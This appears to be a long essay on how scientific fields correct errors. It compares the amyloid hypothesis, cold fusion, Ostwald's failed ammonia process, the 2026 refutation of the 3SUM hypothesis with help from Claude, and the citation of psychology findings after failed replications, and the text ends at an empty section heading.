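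The evidence that amyloid causes Alzheimer's is now much better than the evidence that removing it helps people who are already ill. This gap could arise if amyloid starts a process that later continues without it, in which case treatment before symptoms should work far better. One encouraging result comes from people with inherited Alzheimer's mutations, in whom long treatment roughly halved the rate of progression to dementia (hazard ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). However, Blum notes that the sample was small and the comparison group came from outside the study.

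The donanemab prevention trial will be a fairer test of the amyloid hypothesis if the hypothesis's defenders accept the result. Selkoe and Hardy put the start of the disease at least two or three decades before the first symptoms, so if the drug fails, someone could still say that treatment began too late.

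## Cold fusion, synthetic ammonia and the 3SUM hypothesis

Each new version of the amyloid hypothesis takes years to test, but chemists and mathematicians have sometimes found a mistake and stopped relying on it within months.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two electrochemists at the University of Utah, announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion normally requires millions of degrees. They had run a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, using a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce, and small numbers of neutrons, a by-product of fusion.

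In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, Paul von Hippel calls the cold fusion episode a great example of a scientific community correcting the record quickly. Within six months, critics had pointed out inconsistencies in the findings and several laboratories had failed to reproduce them. In November 1989 a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unconvincing and recommended against a special research programme, after which most scientists lost interest.

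A few researchers did not abandon cold fusion. The state of Utah opened a National Cold Fusion Institute in August 1989, when failed replications were already coming in, and closed it in June 1991. The electrochemist Michael McKubre studied cold fusion at SRI International, a research institute in California, until 2002. A 2013 report for Atomic Energy of Canada counted 25 theories of how it might work. If abandonment means that nobody works on an idea any more, cold fusion has lasted longer than radical mastectomy, but its remaining supporters have had little influence on other researchers.

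Cold fusion was also easy to give up, because in March 1989 almost nobody had trained students in it or built a laboratory around it, and physicists had strong theoretical reasons to doubt it. The episode shows how fast scientists can reject a new claim, which is easier than abandoning a paradigm they already work in.

### Ostwald's ammonia and Haber's gold

In 1898 the British scientist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of food by about 1930 unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in air. Two years later Wilhelm Ostwald announced that he had achieved the essential step, making ammonia. Ostwald, whose school had opposed the young Planck, was among the most eminent chemists in Germany and already a strong candidate for the new Nobel Prize. He applied for a patent and offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks.

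BASF asked a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, to repeat the work. At best Bosch got a couple of drops of ammonia before the reaction stopped, which made no sense if the nitrogen was coming from the air. He eventually traced the problem to Ostwald's iron catalyst, some of which contained a little iron nitride, a compound of iron and nitrogen. The ammonia was getting its nitrogen from the nitride, so production ended when the nitride ran out.

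BASF turned the process down, and Ostwald complained that the company had relied on a "newly hired, inexperienced, know-nothing chemist". Scientists often blame the replicator when a replication fails, and sometimes they are right. Ostwald's complaint failed because Bosch could explain where the ammonia had come from and Ostwald couldn't make the process work at BASF either. Ostwald withdrew the patent application. Fritz Haber, a less prominent chemist, solved the problem nine years after Ostwald's announcement. Bosch reproduced Haber's result and scaled it up, and BASF opened the first ammonia factory in 1913.

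Haber later made a mistake of his own, which took longer to discover. After the First World War, Germany owed 132 billion gold marks in reparations, and Haber set out to extract gold from sea water to help pay them. His laboratory found several methods, one of which would have been profitable if sea water contained 65 micrograms of gold per litre, as an article from 1878 had suggested. Haber's backers built him a laboratory on an ocean liner, and in 1923 he discovered at sea that the true concentration was more than 10,000 times lower.

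This was literature anchoring, and Haber's prestige made it worse. Von Hippel suspects that people might have laughed at anyone else who proposed the scheme, but other scientists joined Haber because he had already made "bread from air". Von Hippel concludes that careful scientists check everything themselves. Nobody has time to do that, but Haber could have started by checking the one number that determined whether the project was worth doing.

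### Practical use and controlled conditions

Von Hippel gives two reasons why chemists and physicists caught these errors faster than social scientists usually catch theirs. The first is practical use. BASF knew that criticism would annoy Ostwald, but it wanted to sell ammonia, and a process that made none was worthless to everyone, including Ostwald. The second is control over conditions. A chemist has to state the temperature, pressure and catalyst, and if a colleague uses the same ones and gets a different result, one of them has made a mistake. When a social programme fails, its supporters can always blame some feature of the setting that nobody had specified.

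A reader of the essay objected that medicine is also a natural science and has been "notoriously slow to self-correct". This is a serious problem for the first reason, because radical mastectomy had at least as practical a purpose as synthetic ammonia, yet surgeons kept it as their standard operation for breast cancer for about eighty years.

Practical use probably helps only when the people who rely on an idea can see it fail and lose something when it does. BASF could see that its apparatus was producing nothing, and it stood to waste a million marks. A surgeon whose patient's cancer came back years later could not see what a smaller operation would have done, and was paid either way. Drug companies are more like BASF because they lose a lot of money when an amyloid drug fails, but they wait much longer to find out.

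The second reason holds up better in the comparison with medicine. Patients differ in ways doctors cannot control, so surgeons could say they had operated too late, and defenders of the depression gene 5-HTTLPR could say a study had measured the wrong kind of stress. But even in chemistry, controlled conditions help only when somebody repeats the work. The gold estimate was 45 years old when Haber tested it. Von Hippel's friends in the natural sciences told him that unreliable results in their fields tend to survive in backwaters, where only one laboratory has the equipment and the others aren't very interested.

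### The 3SUM hypothesis

Theoretical computer science offers a way to separate the two explanations, because its conditions are perfectly controlled and many of its results have no practical use.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list, then takes each number a in turn and searches for two others that add up to −a. Each search starts with the smallest and largest numbers in the list. If their sum is too low, it replaces the smaller number with the next one up, and if the sum is too high, it replaces the larger with the next one down. Each search takes at most about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

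For decades nobody found a much faster algorithm. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm runs in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A similar hypothesis concerned all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about n³ steps for n points, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm runs in n^(3−ε).

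These hypotheses were central to fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how fast computers can solve particular problems. Researchers can seldom prove outright that a problem is hard, so they use reductions, which convert one problem into another. If a faster algorithm for some problem would also give a faster one for 3SUM, anyone who believes the 3SUM hypothesis should expect the first problem to be hard.

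*Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) describes a reduction of this kind that Gajentaan and Overmars published in 1995. It marks numbers as points on three equally spaced parallel lines. Points at positions a, c and b on the first, second and third lines lie in a straight row exactly when a + b = 2c, so finding three such points is a form of 3SUM. The reduction then replaces each line with a wall that has a small hole at every marked point. A long rod can slide through all three walls only if three holes line up, so a faster way to plan a rod's route past obstacles would also solve 3SUM faster.

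Researchers built up many of these results over three decades. In 2026, Kuszmaul, Mathialagan and Vassilevska Williams still described the 3SUM hypothesis as "central in fine-grained complexity".

The evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis was thin. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a note he had written about two years earlier on why he believed the hypothesis. Many people had tried and failed to beat n², and he thought it could not be done. He had a better argument for the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, namely that a fast algorithm for one key problem would give fast algorithms for a huge class of others. He wished there were a similar argument for 3SUM.

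### The refutation

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses. Its algorithms solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995 when the inputs are whole numbers that are not extremely large.

For a list of a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.011, so the new 3SUM algorithm would save roughly 1% of the steps. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. Both figures ignore the new method's enormous fixed overhead. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small.

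Known reductions turn both problems into a question about multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. One has N rows and only D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed. Computing each of these separately takes D steps, or N²√D in total. Computing the whole product with the best known methods takes slightly more than N² steps, most of them spent on unneeded entries. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps.

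It does this by adapting a recursive multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. The method splits the calculation into branches, and the new algorithm skips the branches that no wanted entry needs. Each wanted entry needs many branches but shares nearly all of them with other entries, so the total number of branches stays small.

Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the original proof. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research version to study open problems in cryptography. One task was to check and improve cryptographic schemes whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Instead, Claude found a faster way to solve the problem, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (units of text) with no human input. Anthropic sent the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, and they simplified and extended it. An internal Anthropic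 model then verified the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Vassilevska Williams had come close years before. She had suspected since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had tried much the same approach with other multiplication methods. Her student Shyan Akmal tried a few more and wrote up the attempts in notes that no one touched after March 2023. After the proof appeared, Vassilevska Williams gave the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper stating the conjectures to two publicly available Claude models. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts.

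The experiment used only one run per model with the notes, and Vassilevska Williams already knew that Coppersmith's paper was the right one to attach. Still, it suggests that researchers could have refuted the 3SUM hypothesis a few years earlier if someone had developed a promising idea further. That delay would not count as inertia as defined here, because there was no evidence against the hypothesis to ignore. The field went three decades without a test of the hypothesis and responded almost at once when one came.

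### What happened to the results that depended on it

The refutation upset many people in the field, but the arguments were mostly about credit and why Anthropic had approached these two researchers and not others. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) cites four papers that had given simpler proofs or faster 3SUM algorithms by November.

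A proof is much harder to explain away than the evidence a surgeon or a psychologist faces, so the field's power, in the terms of the mastectomy model, was about as high as it can be. Researchers also had less to lose by accepting the result than it might seem. A surgeon who accepted the randomised trials had to accept that many patients had lost their chest muscles for nothing, whereas every reduction from 3SUM is still a correct theorem. The reductions just no longer gave any reason to think a problem was hard, which is why Fischer said the lower bounds based on the two hypotheses had become "vacuous".

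The effect on each problem depended on the direction of the reduction. Some problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM or APSP, so a faster algorithm for either carried over to them. One example is comparing two tree-shaped structures, which biologists do with folded RNA molecules. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a great success for the field, since reductions designed to show hardness now work as algorithms. Other problems, such as deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line, were only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM. There is no faster algorithm for these, but researchers no longer have the old reason to stop looking for one.

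Fischer tried to rescue some of the lost results within weeks, partly because colleagues were teaching courses that autumn and much of their material had "disappeared overnight". He pointed out that the argument about the rod also works with four or more walls, which let him base the hardness of nineteen geometric problems on a different assumption, the k-AP Hypothesis. It states that finding k evenly spaced numbers in a set of whole numbers up to N takes about N² steps when k is at least four. The new technique suits problems that combine three inputs, and finding four evenly spaced numbers combines four, so he thought the hypothesis looked safe.

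About a month later, in November, Fischer (2026) refuted the replacement himself in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, with a proof that came almost entirely from ChatGPT and Claude. The new algorithm breaks the calculation into many smaller pieces and combines the four inputs of each piece in whichever order requires less computation. It also refutes the Hyperclique Hypothesis, a better-established assumption. The nineteen problems are open again, as are many others that had depended on that hypothesis. In late October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another foundation of the field, and OpenAI had independently done the same.

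Kuhn's claim that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another does not fit this case well, because complexity theorists dropped the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses before agreeing on replacements. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest limiting the old hypotheses to algorithms that avoid algebraic tricks, or assuming that a version of the matrix problem that their method does not speed up is hard. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that 3SUM takes at least n^1.5 steps, and keeping that conjecture until an AI finds a faster algorithm. So far the main evidence for any of these proposals is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, which was also the main evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis.

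## Citations to psychology findings after they fail to replicate

Complexity theorists stopped relying on the 3SUM hypothesis once they had a proof against it. Psychologists seldom get evidence that strong and are more likely to get a failed replication. They have seen hundreds of these since about 2012, so psychology is a good place to measure how a field responds.

### How many findings replicate

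This run of failures is known as the replication crisis. The largest attempt to measure it is SCORE, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, education and related subjects. It counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original.

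By that standard, 55.1% of the claims replicated. The team tested several claims from some papers, and the replication rate is 49.3% (95% interval 43.8% to 54.7%) if each paper counts once. Psychology's rate was typical, at 49.0% of 58 papers.

The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for, so for a typical finding that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

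Some shrinkage in effect sizes was inevitable, because the team chose only positive results to replicate, and results that reached significance partly by luck are usually weaker when repeated. Low statistical power explains less of the shrinkage, because half the replications had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, though they had less chance of detecting a much smaller one.

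The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Across thirteen measures it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original result, so it is hardly an independent check. Tyner and colleagues stress that a single failure does not show that the original claim was wrong, because replicators can miss a real effect or unknowingly change something important. A psychologist who hears of one failed replication should therefore trust the finding less, but need not drop it at once.

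An earlier project had similar results. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 experiments from prominent psychology journals. Between a third and a half of the replications succeeded, according to *Did you know this study was replicated?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026). The project is now mainly of historical interest, but it gave researchers an early chance to see whether failed replications would affect citations.

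### What happened to the citations

Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles from 2008 that the 2015 project had tried to replicate. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced an article's citations by 5% to 9%, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication attempt. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, used 95 replications from the same project and found little evidence that citations changed. Because both analyses rely on the same set of replications, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sets.

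Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect. They collected 228 papers that had failed to replicate and used each paper's earlier citations to predict how many it would otherwise have received. In simplified form, their main model is

log(citations + 1) = expected path + β₁·Failed + β₂·Years since failure

A paper's expected citation path depends on its age, its year of publication and its usual citation rate. The variable "Failed" changes from 0 to 1 when the failed replication appears. The estimate for β₁ is −0.146, so citations drop at first, and the estimate for β₂ is −0.094, so they fall further behind the expected path each year.

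Clark and colleagues report an average fall of 14%, from 24.09 predicted citations to 20.82. This matches β₁ alone (e^−0.146 = 0.864), so the figure appears to leave out the yearly decline. With that decline included, the model predicts a loss of about 35% three years after the failed replication (1 − e^(−0.146 − 3 × 0.094)). The gap widens over time in all their alternative models, but its size is uncertain, with three-year losses ranging from about 12% to 46%.

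*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined four psychology findings whose failed replications were hard to miss. Each replication involved many laboratories, used a sample at least 23 times the size of the original, and found an effect close to zero. The findings were ego depletion (described below), the claim that a person's facial expression affects their feelings, and two claims that glimpses of money or the American flag shift people's political views. Hardwicke's team read the citing articles to see whether they supported the original finding.

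Annual citations to the facial-expression paper fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, and the share of favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%. Annual citations to the other papers did not change substantially.

| Study | Papers | Compared with | Citations after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel | 98 articles from 2008 | Articles that replicated | 5–9% lower, not distinguishable from zero |
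| Schafmeister | 95 replicated studies | Several alternative groups | Little evidence of change |
| Hardwicke and colleagues | 5 articles in 4 prominent cases | Articles from the same journal and year | Modest fall for one, little change for the rest |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 papers that failed | The same papers before failure | 14% lower, with the gap growing |

### Why the estimates differ

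The choice of comparison matters most. If the replication crisis made psychologists warier of all small studies, citations would fall for papers that replicated as well as those that did not, and von Hippel's comparison between the two groups would not show this decline. Clark's team would attribute it to the failed replications, because their model allows for steady trends over the years but not for a downturn that began when most of the failures were appearing. They acknowledge that criticism of old research habits, or other new work on the same topics, may have caused part of the decline they measured. Von Hippel's estimate is therefore more likely to be too low, and Clark's too high.

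Von Hippel's study could also easily have missed a real effect because its sample was small. Clark and colleagues calculate that their design needs about 100 failed papers to detect the initial drop reliably, and at most about two-thirds of von Hippel's 98 articles had failed. Small genetic studies similarly could not rule out an effect of 5-HTTLPR.

The length of follow-up probably explains less, because it was similar in the two studies. Hardwicke's team stopped three to five years after each replication, which would miss most of an effect that builds up over years. But Clark's team had only 1,115 yearly counts from after the failures, or about five years per paper.

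The individual replications from 2015 were also easy to overlook. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that the project's main report did not cite the original studies, so a reader who looked up later citations to one of those studies would not have found the report. Clark's sample includes failures from large projects and others the team found by searching for articles about failed direct replications. The latter may have been easier to connect with the original studies. But prominence cannot be the whole explanation, because the replications in Hardwicke's four cases were among the best known in psychology and had little effect on citations.

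A larger study is under way. Wallrich and Röseler (2026), in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, compare papers that have a failed replication with similar papers that do not, using a library of more than 1,000 replications compiled by FORRT, an open-research network. The team presented preliminary results in May 2026, but FORRT's *Making Replications Count* lists the study only as a preregistered plan. For now, it seems reasonable to guess that within a few years of a failed replication, a paper gets 5% to 35% fewer citations than it otherwise would have.

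### Ego depletion and social priming

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported a very large effect in a study of 67 people, a difference of 2.05 standard deviations between two groups. The large literature that followed shows signs of selective publication.

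In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger published a test of ego depletion that 23 laboratories had run on 2,141 people. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15). Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, a leading collaborator, rejected the test as misguided. The laboratories had used a modified version of a computer task from a 2014 study, not the original procedure, so it was reasonable to ask for another test. Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024) reports that Vohs and colleagues then ran their own replication with more than 2,000 participants and could not find the effect either.

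Researchers kept citing the 1998 paper. Hardwicke and colleagues counted 191 citations in 2015 and 199 in 2019. Favourable citations made up 79% of the total before the 23-laboratory test and 77% afterwards. Only about one in five citing articles mentioned the test.

The later figures come from Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who runs Replication Index and has persistently criticized this research. He found nearly 900 citations in 2024 to Baumeister's work on ego depletion, 71% of the peak. However, citations recorded in Web of Science, the database he used, fell across the field after 2021, probably because it dropped some low-quality journals. Citations to social and personality psychology journals averaged 77% of their peaks. After adjusting for that decline, citations to ego depletion were only about 8% lower than expected (0.71 ÷ 0.77 = 0.92), eight years after the failed test.

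Social priming has declined more. This is the idea that slight cues, such as words in a puzzle, can change people's behaviour without their noticing. In a famous 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. A replication with 120 people failed in 2012. That year the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had promoted this research in a bestselling book, wrote an open letter calling it "the poster child of doubts" about the integrity of psychological research.

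Replication Index's *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019) shows that citations to Bargh's work kept rising for a while, perhaps because articles already on their way to publication were still appearing. They peaked in 2014 and by 2024 had fallen to 49% of the peak, about 36% lower than the general decline would predict. Bargh still received more than 800 citations that year. Citations to Diederik Stapel, who faked data and had 58 articles retracted, had fallen to 27% of their peak.

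It is unclear why priming fell so much further than ego depletion. Doubts about priming became public four years earlier, and replicators later reported failures for many different priming effects. The comparison is also rough, because the counts for Bargh cover everything Bargh wrote, while the ego-depletion figure covers a single topic.

### What citation counts miss

Clark and colleagues quote estimates that 3% to 12% of the citations a paper receives after a failed replication are negative, so favourable citations have probably fallen somewhat more than the total. This correction is small. In the ego-depletion case, at most 7% of citations were unfavourable in any year.

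A finding can also remain influential as citations to it fall. Once it has inspired dozens of later papers, researchers start to cite those instead, even though they still believe the original. In *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, an exchange about how to fund replications, Jordan Dworkin argues that one failed replication can do little by then, because researchers who still trust the later papers have no strong reason to change course. If so, replicators should test influential findings early.

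The most serious omission from citation counts is researchers who quietly leave a topic. Suppose 100 researchers each write one article a year on a topic, with 80 citing the founding study favourably and 20 citing it neutrally. After a replication fails, 30 of the 80 conclude that the effect is not real and move to other subjects, and 15 of the 20 neutral researchers also leave. Of the 55 articles now written each year, 50 cite the study favourably, so the favourable share rises from 80% to 91% even though 30 people have changed their minds.

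Total citations nearly halve in this example, but the 1998 ego-depletion paper had no such drop between 2015 and 2019, so either few people left or others replaced them. Departures may have mattered more for social priming. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* cites a report in *Nature* that research using social priming had declined rapidly, although the evidence was anecdotal.

Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto is one researcher who gave up on ego depletion after taking part in a large replication that failed. Replication Index found that Inzlicht published more than 100 articles over the following decade or so, and that their annual citations peaked higher than those of the earlier work. Changing direction evidently need not end a career, though Inzlicht was already well established.

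Few researchers say publicly that they no longer believe their own results. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) collected statements from psychologists who did. The articles they disowned had been cited 1,559 times by April 2020, a small number for an entire discipline. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016) argues that psychologists mostly abandon hypotheses because they lose interest, and rarely because of a decisive negative result. Citation studies that cover only a few years could easily miss such a slow process.

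### Unaware or unconvinced?

Researchers who keep citing a finding after it fails to replicate may not know about the failure, or they may know and disagree. Citation counts would look much the same in either case, but only a lack of awareness is easy to remedy.

Researchers are often unaware that a finding has failed to replicate. A 2021 replication with more than 10,800 participants did not support the result of Ellen Langer's 1975 paper on the "illusion of control". According to *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, researchers cited the replication 42 times in four years while still citing Langer's paper about 200 times a year. Search engines are partly responsible. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to “Self-Correction”* explains that tools such as Google Scholar favour papers that already have many citations, so a new replication appears below the study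 it contradicts, which is a form of literature anchoring.

Some authors know about a failed replication and still side with the original study. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 such articles, all of which cited both studies, and only 31 gave a reason. Across all the articles that defended an original study, the usual argument was that the replication had differed in some important way.

Most of these defenders were not protecting their own results. Of the 45 articles with such arguments, three shared an author with the original study, and nine had a past collaborator of its first author. The team matched surnames, so it may have missed some. Circles like those around the star scientists in Azoulay's study seem less important here, although many of the other defenders had presumably built their own research on the finding.

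Hardwicke's team cites an experiment in which psychologists who saw replication results revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only modestly.

*FLoRA-Notify* (2026) describes a randomised trial that could show how much awareness of replications affects what researchers cite. The researchers will email some authors of preprints (papers posted before peer review) to tell them that someone has tried to replicate a study they cited. Other authors will get no email. The team will then check whether the authors add the replication to their references or drop the original study. A large difference between the groups would mean that much of psychology's slowness to abandon failed findings comes from poor indexing, which software can fix. If the difference is small, it is more likely that researchers keep citing these findings because they want to believe them or lose little by citing them.

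## Why researchers cite findings they expect to fail

Some researchers may cite findings they never believed. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) raised this possibility with data on 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Before the results came out, other researchers bet on them and predicted fairly well which papers would fail. Yet the papers that failed received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the replications appeared, and only 12% of the failed papers' later citations acknowledged the failure.

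If this is right, scientists as a group can tell which results are shaky and cite them anyway, so telling them about failed replications might achieve little. There is better evidence that they can identify shaky results than that they cite them more often than solid ones.

### How well can researchers predict replication?

The idea of betting on scientific claims comes from Robin Hanson. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* cites his paper "Could gambling save science?"

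In a replication market, participants receive tokens and trade contracts that each pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating should buy at any price below 0.70 and sell at any price above it, so the closing price is a rough estimate of the group's probability. Too few people trade in each market for buyers and sellers to find one another easily, so software acts as the dealer. It sets the price by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule:

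price = 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b))

where q is the number of contracts traders have bought minus the number they have sold, and b is a constant that determines how far each trade moves the price. If b is 20, a purchase of 20 contracts raises the price from 0.50 to 0.73. At the end, the organisers exchange tokens for money. A survey is simpler: it asks each person for a probability and averages the answers.

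Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four studies that had used both prediction markets and surveys, covering 103 findings. Participants could read the plan for each replication before they traded. If a price of at least 0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about half of the findings replicated, and coin tosses would have been right about half the time.

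Both groups of forecasts were too optimistic. The average price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Traders were nearly always right when they predicted failure, since only three of the 31 findings they rated below 0.50 replicated. But they also expected success from about 25 findings that failed, nearly half of all failures. Anyone who cited those findings was probably citing something most colleagues believed.

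The forecasts may also depend less on expert judgement than they seem to. Gordon and colleagues report that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest, which works out to 34 of 46 findings and 16 of 57. Someone who used only that cut-off to predict replication would have been right 75 times out of 103, which is as accurate as the markets. Traders did know something more, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that prices still predicted replication after controlling for the original study's statistical power. Still, any reader could have found much of the same information in the original paper. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) also found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced forecasters.

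The SCORE programme also collected human forecasts of replicability for 3,000 papers. One team used surveys and markets, and another had groups discuss each claim before combining their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* checked the forecasts against 37 replications and reports typical accuracies of 73% for the first team and 68% for the second. With so few replications, the 95% interval for the 73% figure is roughly 57% to 85%. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher rates of 76% and 78%, but these use the measure on which each team scored best.

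Software did worse than people at predicting which claims would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI systems that SCORE teams trained to imitate the human forecasts. None could tell replicable claims from the others. SCORE began in 2019, so these systems are a poor guide to what current models can do, and a public competition that started in 2025 gives more recent evidence. The competition scored entries by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and forecasting 50% every time earns 0.25. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, no team beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which used a different set of studies on health behaviour. Even in the third round, 61% of the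 claims that the models rated most likely to replicate did so, against 29% of those they rated least likely.

The table puts these results together, with the competition's accuracy figures from *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

| Forecasts | Findings checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Markets, four pooled studies | 103 | 73% |
| Surveys, four pooled studies | 103 | 66% |
| SCORE surveys and markets | 37 | 73% |
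| SCORE group discussion | 37 | 68% |
| AI competition, round 1 (median) | 132 | 51% |
| AI competition, round 2 (median) | 130 | 63% |

Human forecasts of replication outcomes are informative but far from reliable. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69). They concluded that people learn much more from running the replication than from forecasting it.

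### Are failed findings really cited more?

The press release for Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's paper said that papers that cannot be replicated "are cited 153 times more". In a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that the true result was 153 more citations per paper, not 153 times as many. Gelman also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that researchers should not classify papers as replicable or nonreplicable based on one replication.

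The three projects selected papers mainly by journal, date and type of study, so the gap is unlikely to be an artefact of replicators picking famous studies that looked doubtful.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found no excess of citations for failed papers. Raff had two main objections to the original analysis. It used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, whereas the citation counts had a mean of 438 and a variance of 504,639. It also pooled fields with very different citation habits, so that an uneven mix of successes and failures across fields could look like an effect of replication. Raff's alternative gives each field its own baseline and its own effect. Leaving out the parts that track how citations change with a paper's age, it is

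log(expected citations) = b_field + β_field × Replicated

where "Replicated" is 1 for papers that replicated and 0 for the others. The model assumes that the β values come from a common distribution, so fields with few papers borrow some information from the rest. It also allows the counts to vary much more than a Poisson model does. Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in economics, psychology or the social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. In medicine, which Raff added, papers that replicated received more citations.

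These objections are weaker than they look. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had already given each project its own baseline, and they used standard errors that allow for extra variance. The choice of papers may matter more. Raff analysed 139 papers and could not work out why the original study had only 80. According to its methods section, the study included only papers for which someone had run a prediction market. The other 59 are presumably the remaining psychology papers, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found a small, non-significant gap in psychology. But they report similar overall results with nearly all the psychology papers included, so the sample cannot explain the whole disagreement. Raff's separate estimates are also imprecise, because there were only 18 economics papers and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*.

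Studies with larger samples support Raff. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* examined replication attempts for 190 studies and found that citations did not predict which attempts succeeded. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) used a machine learning model to estimate the replicability of 14,126 papers and also found no relationship with citations. That result deserves less weight, because *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found that the model's training data contained duplicate papers and that its scores partly reflected writing style.

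Replicability and citations are most likely roughly unrelated. This reduces the puzzle but doesn't resolve it, because people who can partly tell which findings are shaky might be expected to cite them less.

The 12% figure for citing papers that acknowledged a failed replication is harder to dispute, because it comes from roughly 2,000 papers that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's team could read and classify. Some of these papers were probably already in press when the replication appeared, but delay cannot be the main reason so few acknowledged the failure, since the share did not rise steadily over time. In psychology, it was 10% in 2016, 8% in 2017, 21% in 2018 and 7% in 2019.

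### The people who forecast and the people who cite

Nobody in these studies both forecast whether a paper would replicate and decided whether to cite it. Gordon and colleagues recruited their forecasters through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter, and people who volunteer for a replication market have probably thought about replication more than most. Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020) reports that most participants in one SCORE project were early- or mid-career academics from several disciplines. These forecasters had money at stake and a direct question to answer, unlike an author choosing citations for an introduction.

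A crowd can also judge findings more accurately than its typical member. If 51 people each had a 60% chance of being right about a finding, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Real forecasters share many of the same errors, so they gain much less from pooling their judgments. Still, a market price of 0.30 does not mean that each trader thought the finding had a 30% chance, and it is even weaker evidence of what the thousands of researchers who never traded believed.

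The studies show that some members of a research community can spot many weak findings while others go on citing them. They do not show that individual researchers cite findings they expect to fail. Showing that would require asking researchers for a forecast about each paper in their own reference lists.

### Why doubtful findings keep their citations

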